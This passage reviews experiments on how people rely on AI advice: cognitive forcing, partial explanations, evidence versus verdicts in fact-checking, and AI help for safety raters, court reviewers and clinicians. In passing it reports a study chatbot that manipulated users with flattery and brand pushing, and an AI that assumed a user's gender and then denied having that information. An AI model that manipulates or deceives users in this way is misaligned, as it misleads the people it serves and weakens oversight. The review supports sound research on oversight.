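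Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) later tested a broader version of the proposal in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They asked people to choose exercises for fictional patients. They first gave 142 people different kinds of AI help at random. A program then learned from those records which kind of help tended to produce the most right answers, given the person's need for cognition, the AI's uncertainty and other circumstances. The program's options included giving a full recommendation, giving a partial explanation and withholding the answer, according to Harvard's engineering school.

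In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who got this adaptive help made more accurate decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation. People with high and low need for cognition both benefited. These experiments support varying the help, but they don't directly test selective forcing, because the program chose among several kinds of help and some of the gain may have come from hiding suggestions that were likely to be wrong.

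A version of the program designed to help people learn the task was less successful. People learned significantly more from it than from the version designed for accuracy, but only in the smaller experiment and only if they had low need for cognition. *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), Bucinca's doctoral dissertation, starts with cognitive forcing and argues more broadly that AI tools should protect workers' skills as well as improve their decisions.

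In the exercise task, people with low need for cognition were also unlikely to request the AI's help when it wasn't shown automatically. If the same was true in the meal task, the request button may have protected these people from wrong suggestions mainly because they worked without the AI. They would then also have missed the right suggestions, which were three times as common.

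## Later tests of forcing: first judgments, partial explanations and writing plans

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as showing that forcing reduced reliance on the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. If they are correct, forcing may make people use the AI less without making them much better at checking it. Later experiments, with professionals and longer tasks, help to distinguish using the AI less from checking it better.

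### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the answer-first design on specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's estimates and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own reading first, then saw the estimates and flags and could revise.

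If a first reading helps people check the AI better, they should reject more of its wrong answers and still accept its right ones. If people become attached to their first reading, they should reject more of both. Psychologists call this attachment anchoring, or giving too much weight to whatever one saw or decided first. People can anchor on the AI's answer if they see it first, or on their own if they answer first.

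| | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a finding: radiologist marked it present | 71% | 65% |
| AI wrong: radiologist agreed with it | 38% | 34% |
| AI right: radiologist disagreed with it | 4% | 6% |
| Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| "The AI made me faster" (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The radiologists who made their own reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The right answer was taken to be the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists. That view is most reliable for findings on which experts seldom disagree, so the figures for right and wrong calls cover only those findings. With so few participants, a four-point gap could be due to chance.

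Taken at face value, the results mean that reading first prevented four errors per 100 wrong AI calls and lost two right answers per 100 right ones. At those rates, reading first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. Total accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI at once, 90% for those who read first and 94% for the AI alone. These totals are a poor measure of skill because only 7% of the findings were present, so answering "no" every time would have scored 93%.

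The eight radiologists who read first made 10,560 judgments and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's, nearly always to agree with it. They kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the two differed, but the AI was probably right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. The radiologists and the AI still disagreed on 11% of findings, and the AI was four percentage points more accurate. Since exactly one side is right when two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, that 11% must have consisted of about 7.5% where the AI was right and 3.5% where the radiologists were. If the radiologists had checked each disagreement carefully, they should have changed many more of their judgments.

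Anchoring would explain this, but so would the effort of going back. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a radiologist who has finished an image must stop, reassess it and reaffirm each judgment, and they found in their logs that people often spent little time on the AI's output at that stage. Some radiologists also considered the tool inaccurate. The second group's final answers were close to an unaided baseline, so reading the image first protected them from the AI's mistakes mostly because the AI had little influence on their decisions.

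The radiologists who saw the AI's output at once seem to have treated disagreement with it as a reason to check further. When they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who read the images before seeing the output. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. But some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few could account for much of the difference.

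They also followed the AI's flags less closely when more was at stake. They marked less urgent flagged findings as present 76% of the time, compared with 65% in the group that read first. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. This is how people would behave if they chose how hard to check, but the researchers decided on this comparison only after seeing the results.

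Reading first took no measurable extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that a real delay could have gone undetected. The radiologists who read first rated the AI much lower for speed. They had already finished the job when they saw its answer, so it could save them little time.

Forcing also failed on another kind of medical judgment, the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In an experiment with 373 people, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026, *AI Watchdog*) found that three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people with low need for cognition.

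### Showing half of an explanation

A gentler way to make people think is to give them some of the AI's reasoning and let them work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a given length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

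People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full one. If people overrelied mainly because they don't think, the partial explanation should have worked best, since it gave them a start but left them the most to think about. On these tasks, making suggestions easier to check reduced overreliance more than making people put in more effort, much as highlighting the paths did in the mazes.

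The experiments don't show that forcing is useless, because a partial explanation demands more thought than a full one but also contains less information. The extra thought may have helped, but not enough to make up for the missing information. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving everyone the full explanation and requiring half of them to attempt an answer first.

The break-even rule shows how a partial explanation, meant to make people think, can lead them to skip checking the answer. In the lease example, a check is worth up to 22 seconds of the worker's time when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The check is worth doing if a full explanation cuts it to 15 seconds, but a sensible worker will skip it if a partial explanation leaves 40 seconds of work.

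De Jong and colleagues suggest partial explanations for fields such as medical diagnosis, where overreliance does the most harm. But their results support full explanations wherever those make errors visible. Partial explanations might work better where a full one would sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, as with the written arguments for exam answers, but shortest-path and spelling tasks are poor tests of that. They also found that people with high need for cognition gained more from the explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues had looked for this effect in the maze tasks but found no clear signs of it.

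### Questions about a writing plan

Answering first takes a lot of work when the answer is a page of text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a document and then write a correct reply. Those who wrote their own reply first borrowed less from the AI's reply, but this did not undo the harm from the AI's errors. The researchers also warn that people may compensate for the extra effort by relying on the AI more in later tasks.

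Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) looked for a step that takes less effort. Many AI tools now show a plan, a short list of the steps they will take, before or alongside a long piece of writing. A reader can check six steps faster than a 500-word draft, and a mistake in the plan often explains what is wrong with the draft. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

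Each participant got one of four treatments between reading the draft and giving feedback on it:

- *Assumptions:* they picked a step of the plan and chose, from a short list, what the AI must have assumed, or wrote their own answer.
- *What-if:* they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both:* they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
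- *No forcing:* they clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers counted a person as overreliant if their written feedback accepted a faulty plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question. That difference was statistically significant but probably no more than about 19 percentage points, judging by the published effect size. The test treated each person's three judgments as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

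No forcing step significantly reduced overreliance compared with the proceed button. One reason may be that everyone, including the group with no forcing, had to rate how ready the plan and draft were before the forcing step, so even the comparison group had already stopped to judge the AI's work. The main analysis shows only that the assumptions question led to less overreliance than the what-if question, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". Underreliance, measured on the two sound plans, didn't differ significantly between groups.

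A second analysis, in the appendix, adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and its figures point the other way:

| Treatment | People | Adjusted accuracy as published | Accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| No forcing | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

The published figures rank the assumptions question as the worst treatment, although the paper describes them as consistent with its main results. The most likely explanation is that the model counted wrong judgments as right ones. Swapping them gives exactly the ranking in the main analysis. This error would also explain why the appendix reports better accuracy on the faulty plans while the main analysis reports worse. The appendix also gives two p-values for the comparison between the assumptions question and no forcing, 0.002 and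 0.33, and a correction for multiple comparisons couldn't explain a gap that large. Until someone reruns the analysis, the assumptions question is best treated as promising but unconfirmed.

The four groups reported about the same overall mental load. People rated the assumptions question the least demanding of the three forcing treatments, and significantly less demanding than the two questions together. These ratings were on a five-point scale, so they don't show how many minutes each step added.

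Participants' opinions of the steps did not reliably reflect how well they worked. They rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. They also reported similar amounts of critical thinking in all four groups. The researchers recorded how often people revised their rating of the AI's work after the forcing step, as a sign of changing trust. People revised it more often with the assumptions question than with no question, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for personal traits. A revision could also be in the wrong direction.

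In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions. Six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start. They then went back to a step of the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that the source didn't contain. Another said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

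The assumptions question may have worked better because it left readers with less checking to do. GPT-4o had written a specific question for each step, with a plausible assumption among the options, so readers only had to compare that assumption with the task. The what-if question used the same template for every plan, and readers had to imagine the consequences themselves. If so, the experiment is partly another case of easier checking, even though both questions are forcing steps.

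### Interrupting only when an error is likely

In adaptive forcing, the interface interrupts people only when they need it. Experiments have used people's trust, the AI's confidence and software that reads the AI's output to trigger the interruption.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) examined how people's trust in an AI affected whether they accepted its answers. Participants answered 30 questions, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's, making a final choice and learning who was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors had first disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

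In one experiment, people answering science questions had to wait ten seconds before their final choice whenever their trust was above 8. The pause reduced overreliance and improved their final answers. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help people accept more of its right answers. No group had to pause every time, so the experiment doesn't show that selective pauses work better than constant ones.

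Their experiments on counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI might be wrong, did include that comparison. Showing counter-explanations only when trust was high cut overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse than with none. This may be because people stop reading a warning that always appears.

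Someone with high trust in an AI is likely to accept an error, but their trust doesn't indicate whether the AI has made one. Trust is also hard to measure outside an experiment because few people would rate it after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring trust from how people used the system, but none was accurate enough.

The AI's own confidence is easier to obtain. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) works out how to divide a fixed amount of time among decisions when people tend to anchor on the AI's answers. Under its assumptions, the best policy is to give people as much time as possible when the AI's confidence is low and as little as possible when it is high. In practice, the researchers recommend allowing some time for confident answers too, in case the AI's confidence is unreliable.

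*Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared showing people only the AI's confidence with designs that also used an estimate of how likely the person was to be right. When the AI was confident but wrong, people did significantly worse with its confidence alone than with two of the other designs. Such an estimate also indicates whether making the person think is likely to help.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or pushing a brand. In one group, an animated dog warned people when separate software detected a tactic. This group followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in a group with no warnings. Another group, which also had to write a response to each warning, followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either. There were only about 30 people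 per group, and following a slanted recommendation isn't the same as accepting a wrong answer. But the benefit seems to have come from the warning, and there was no sign that forced writing added to it.

Based on the estimate from the meal experiment, a 30-second wait before every answer adds about 53 minutes of waiting per extra error corrected when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. A software signal that flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would cut this to about nine minutes, because people would wait on only 13.5% of answers, about 30% of which would be wrong. For the office worker, nine minutes is worth about $4.40, compared with the $20 error it would prevent.

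If the software flags right and wrong answers equally often, the time spent per error goes back to 53 minutes, and most errors pass without an interruption. Adaptive forcing therefore depends on a signal that picks out wrong answers much better than chance. A signal too inaccurate for blocking answers outright can still be good enough for pauses, because a pause lets the person decide. In the example, blocking every flagged answer would throw away about seven right answers for every three wrong ones. Even with pauses, one wrong answer in five would arrive without one.

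## Fact-checkers shown evidence, a verdict or both

An interface can also make people think for themselves by showing them the evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this with other ways of helping people fact-check sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot.

### The sentences the AI was least sure of

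The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view counted as the right answer. Online workers without that training, who could search the web freely, then rated the same sentences.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini trained for this job. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as a measure of the AI's confidence.

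The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several people on 80.6%. The AI's confidence predicted its errors fairly well. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of its runs agreed, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used people's ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

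The gain is small because people beat the AI by about 11 points on only 15% of the sentences. On those 280 sentences, that is about 30 extra right answers. At the first wave's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, rating them takes about 61 hours, or two hours per extra right answer. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

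These 280 sentences are a hard test for an AI assistant because it is less accurate on them than the people it is supposed to help.

### Ten versions of the assistant

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with different people. One group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations it had picked out as evidence, with links to the sources. Six groups saw combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete arguments side by side, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate.

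The table shows how often individuals in seven of the ten groups were right about the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are converted from the paper's statistical estimates.

| Shown to people | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 72% | about 64% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
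| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 77% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Opposing arguments | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

One caption in the paper gives the first group's accuracy as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which is consistent with the other two figures in its row.

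Search results with evidence were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and even if none of them worked, chance would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. The lead of search results with evidence over most of the other kinds of help could also be due to chance.

Evidence alone raised accuracy by eight points when the AI's hidden verdict was right and made little difference when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but lowered it by about 16 points, to 45%, when the AI was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, about 55% of ratings in that case matched the AI's wrong verdict, compared with 38.5% among people who had no AI help.

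Opposing arguments made no clear difference in either case. People may have ignored them, since they were about twice as long as the next longest kind of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a version trained to do this might have more effect.

### Finding sources and weighing them

Finding good sources often takes the most effort in checking a fact. Jain and colleagues illustrate their assistant with the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Someone checking this without help has to find out how much vitamin C strawberries contain and how much an adult needs, and then decide whether the sources are reliable. The assistant's quotations give 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams of strawberries and a daily requirement of 40 milligrams. A reader who has these quotations mostly needs to compare the two numbers.

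The evidence version of the assistant did the most laborious part, finding the evidence, and left the judgment to the person. This can matter even in such a simple example. Another of the quotations gives the vitamin C in fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams, not 58.8. The AI's written reasoning uses only the higher figure, so someone who reads just that wouldn't know that the sources give different figures. They might notice the difference and look further if they read the quotations.

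Search results alone raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, although the AI took its quotations from them. People had to find the useful passages themselves. This suggests that much of the benefit came from selecting the evidence, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

According to the paper's appendix, every kind of help made people slower, and search results alone slowed them most. The workers were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity, so they had little reason to hurry. The researchers suggest that people with evidence may have spent the extra time visiting the linked pages.

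The extra time doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because the slowest group gained almost nothing. The accuracy bonus also slowed people down without raising overall accuracy. More likely, the evidence made each minute of checking more useful. When people can settle more questions per minute, it can make sense for them to check for longer, so easier verification doesn't necessarily mean shorter checks.

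Preparing the evidence can save time in other settings. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) gave people a list of questions about a claim, with answers that software had found on the web. These briefs made paid workers 10% more accurate and slightly faster. Unpaid volunteers became only slightly more accurate but took about 20% less time, perhaps because they were using their own time.

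Evidence did no harm in the Gemini experiment when the AI's verdict was wrong, possibly because people had no verdict to copy. The quotations may also have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, as Jain and colleagues suggest. They sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right and didn't grade the evidence separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well people cope with misleading evidence.

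### Retrieved passages or an AI's explanation

An earlier experiment had already compared raw sources with an AI's account of them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims about facts on Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help:

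| Shown with the claim | All claims | AI's explanation right | AI's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict. The split is the same for people who didn't see that explanation. The two figures marked "about" are estimates based on those columns.

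ChatGPT had based its explanation on the same ten passages, so people were in effect choosing between reading the sources and reading a summary with a conclusion. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the summary and 2.5 minutes with the passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same, but when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanation gave its wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 46% for people who had only the passages.

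The passages seem to be a slow way to catch errors. They took an extra minute and a half per claim, and the explanation was wrong on 22% of the claims, so each additional error avoided took about 36 minutes. People with passages also did worse on the claims that ChatGPT got right. Over 100 claims, they would make about four fewer errors than people with explanations where ChatGPT was wrong, but about six more where it was right. The extra reading is worthwhile only if believing the AI's errors does more harm than the errors people make without its verdict.

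Whether evidence beats a verdict therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If right and wrong verdicts matter equally, the two kinds of help lead to the same accuracy when

AI's accuracy = loss when it is wrong ÷ (loss when it is wrong + gain when it is right),

where the loss and gain are the effects of replacing evidence with a verdict and explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the loss was 19 points and the gain eight, so the break-even accuracy is about 70%. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence in the Gemini experiment cost about 19 points and gained about seven, for a break-even of about 74%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, slightly above that level, and the Gemini fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time on the doubtful sentences, well below it. The two experiments therefore agree better than their overall scores suggest.

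These break-even figures are rough because each of the five groups in the 2023 experiment had only 16 people. A verdict may also help more only when people's own judgment adds little. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, while people who read them with its explanation were right 74% of the time, so accepting every verdict would have been more accurate and saved the reading time.

People who saw both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who saw only the passages, so they seem to have read both. Most said they relied on the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. The groups are too small to be sure the explanation caused the drop, but there was no sign that showing the passages beside it removed its influence.

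When people did reject a wrong explanation shown without the passages, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One explanation gave facts that supported a claim about where a judge died and was buried, even though it had called the claim false.

Showing people arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but made them less accurate when the single explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. When arguing against it, ChatGPT correctly said that Torre ranks fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia. Without the source, readers could only judge which argument sounded better.

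Passages help only when the search finds the right ones. The ten passages contained all the necessary facts for 81.5% of the claims. On the rest, both people with passages and ChatGPT's explanations were much less accurate.

### Evidence beside a visible verdict

Many tools can't hide the AI's answer, because the answer is what the user asked for. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence shown alongside the AI's answer. People checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife research, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. Beside each detail, people saw the full article, three passages from it, or an AI's explanation.

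People checked answers faster with either passages or an explanation than with the full article. Those with passages judged the answers about as accurately as those with the article, but those with explanations missed more errors. Passages therefore saved time without increasing overreliance, even when people could see the AI's answer. The explanations were a difficult test because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The researchers suggest giving people the full article for complicated answers, where three passages may leave out something important.

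An explanation can also make people less likely to open the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdict on a series of claims, with two source documents one click away. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation. These rates are far above the 1% of visits in which Google users clicked a source in an AI summary, probably because the documents opened on the same screen and participants' only task was to judge the claims.

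The lower rates did not lead to a clear rise in overreliance. People used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts overall, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Perhaps some people learned enough from the explanation to decide, or used it to find the one document that mattered. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much access to them reduced overreliance. The alternative to using a verdict was to say the claim needed more research, which took no extra work because participants didn't have to do the research.

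Evidence without a verdict doesn't always improve decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians decided under time pressure whether injured children in simulations needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that organized the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions. The same display followed by a recommendation significantly improved them, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. However, the difference between the two displays was not significant.

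The clinicians' task differed from fact-checking because they already heard the important information as each case unfolded. The display saved them some remembering but little searching, so it could reduce the work of verification by less. The recommendation came at the end, when many had already chosen an answer, and some said a conflicting recommendation made them reconsider. Reconsidering can't explain all of the improvement, because the answers clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when they had the information display alone. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions.

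### What changed with practice

The benefit of evidence disappeared in a later wave of the Gemini experiment. Jain and colleagues reopened the task to everyone in their pool of workers, many of whom had practised on it or on similar ones. Without AI help, individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they judged 74.1% correctly, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

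Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these people. The version with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. They also seemed to do slightly worse with the version that left out the confidence score than with no help, but that difference could be due to chance.

Verification cost is a plausible explanation. People who have learned where to look and what to ignore can find sources themselves, so an assistant that finds sources saves them less work. A verdict that is right only 60.5% of the time also has more potential to mislead someone who would be right 74% of the time alone. But the researchers did not assign people to practise, so the average may have risen because weaker raters dropped out and better ones came back, even if nobody learned anything.

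The paper's best combined result, 91.3% accuracy, also depends partly on these experienced workers. It used the AI's verdicts for the sentences the AI was sure of. For the other 280, it used majority votes from people who were shown evidence. This complementary performance came from dividing the sentences between the AI and people, so people didn't have to check the AI's verdict on every sentence.

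It is less clear that the evidence caused the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers had let in people from the earlier experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first wave. The later wave gives a fairer comparison because people with and without the evidence came from the same experienced pool. In that wave, combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. Most of the improvement over the AI alone seems to have come from sending the right sentences to people and using their majority vote.

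That approach needs an AI whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on questions about science, long texts and deception, among other subjects. Combining people's answers with the AI's raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, and the experiment was too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

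Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but only the first increase was statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct. Showing two answers still gave them something to copy. A follow-up on safety tasks, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), likewise found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the model's errors.

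## Reviewers given AI help with safety ratings, court filings and teaching videos

In three 2026 studies, people reviewed material with an AI's help. The largest is the follow-up on safety tasks, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by Shi, Christ and colleagues. The other two cover debt cases in a Los Angeles court and ratings of teaching videos. AI help clearly improved accuracy in the court study but hardly changed it in the safety study.

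### Candidate answers and prefilled subtasks

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI. Workers decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question alone, three answered it with one kind of help, and three answered it with another kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

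In the candidate-answer version, people saw up to three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues hid the model's confidence. They also shuffled the answers to discourage people from favoring the first one, as participants had in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

In the subtask version, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller questions and answered each several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, the interface filled in the answer, which the person could edit. The person answered the remaining questions.

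| Help | All questions right | Right where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | n/a |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

"Right" and "wrong" here refer to the answer each model gave when it worked on the whole question alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. By these figures, people shown candidate answers answered about 190 more questions correctly where Sonnet was right and about 220 fewer where it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

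When Sonnet preferred a wrong candidate and another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the reply preferences. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have done far better. People working alone were right on 36.7% of all the questions Sonnet got wrong, even though these questions were hard.

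People could probably tell from the rationales which answer the model preferred. In one conversation, an AI assumed in its answer that a user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. Three people working alone all recognized this as deceptive. The rationale for the correct answer began with a hesitant "one could argue", while the rationale for the wrong answer flatly called the AI's reply "truthful". Two of the three people who saw these rationales chose the wrong answer.

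People given subtasks mostly reviewed answers instead of supplying them. On questions about cultural knowledge, which made up nearly a third of the total, 96% of the subtasks came with an answer filled in, and in 86.5% of those sessions the person had nothing left to answer. For one pair of replies, the prefilled subtasks included which reply was better overall, and all three people followed Gemini in choosing the wrong one. They took one to six minutes, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for people working alone, so the subtasks added reading without making the answer easier to check.

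Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, meaning the results don't establish that the help caused the differences. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

The small overall differences deserve little weight. At one stage, the researchers' software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers on the cultural questions because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. That alone produced most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on those questions, though the researchers fixed it before calculating the published results.

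The drop where the model was wrong is much larger and appears with both kinds of help, but some of it may come from doubtful answer keys. For the reply preferences, the answer counted as right was whatever the original user had preferred, and that user had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the workers had not.

### Court filings with cited passages

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in the creditor's favor without a defense. Court staff still must check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant for this work in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

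A case file runs to about 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the pages most likely to matter and copies out the relevant quotations and tables. Software then searches the original file for each excerpt and drops any it can't find. The language model, GPT-4.1, then writes a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") with a short explanation that cites the passages. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted. Because the software checks each excerpt, the assistant can't easily invent a passage, but it can still misread or overlook one.

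The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case. The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each condition, or 408 in total. If all 66 students had reviewed 12 cases each, there would have been 792 reviews, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Fewer errors | Time saved |
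|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Last payment date, and whether the suit was in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44%* | 18%* |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60%* | 7%* |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57%* | 30% |
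| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5%* | 24% |

An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other time savings range from 24% to 34%. On average, students spent 12.8 seconds less on each requirement and were right 5.3 percentage points more often.

Worledge and colleagues point out that students saved the most time when they had to search many pages for a particular fact. The agreement is usually in a predictable place, so a citation saves little searching. The chain of ownership takes more reasoning after the reviewer has found the documents, and the assistant's citations do less to shorten that reasoning.

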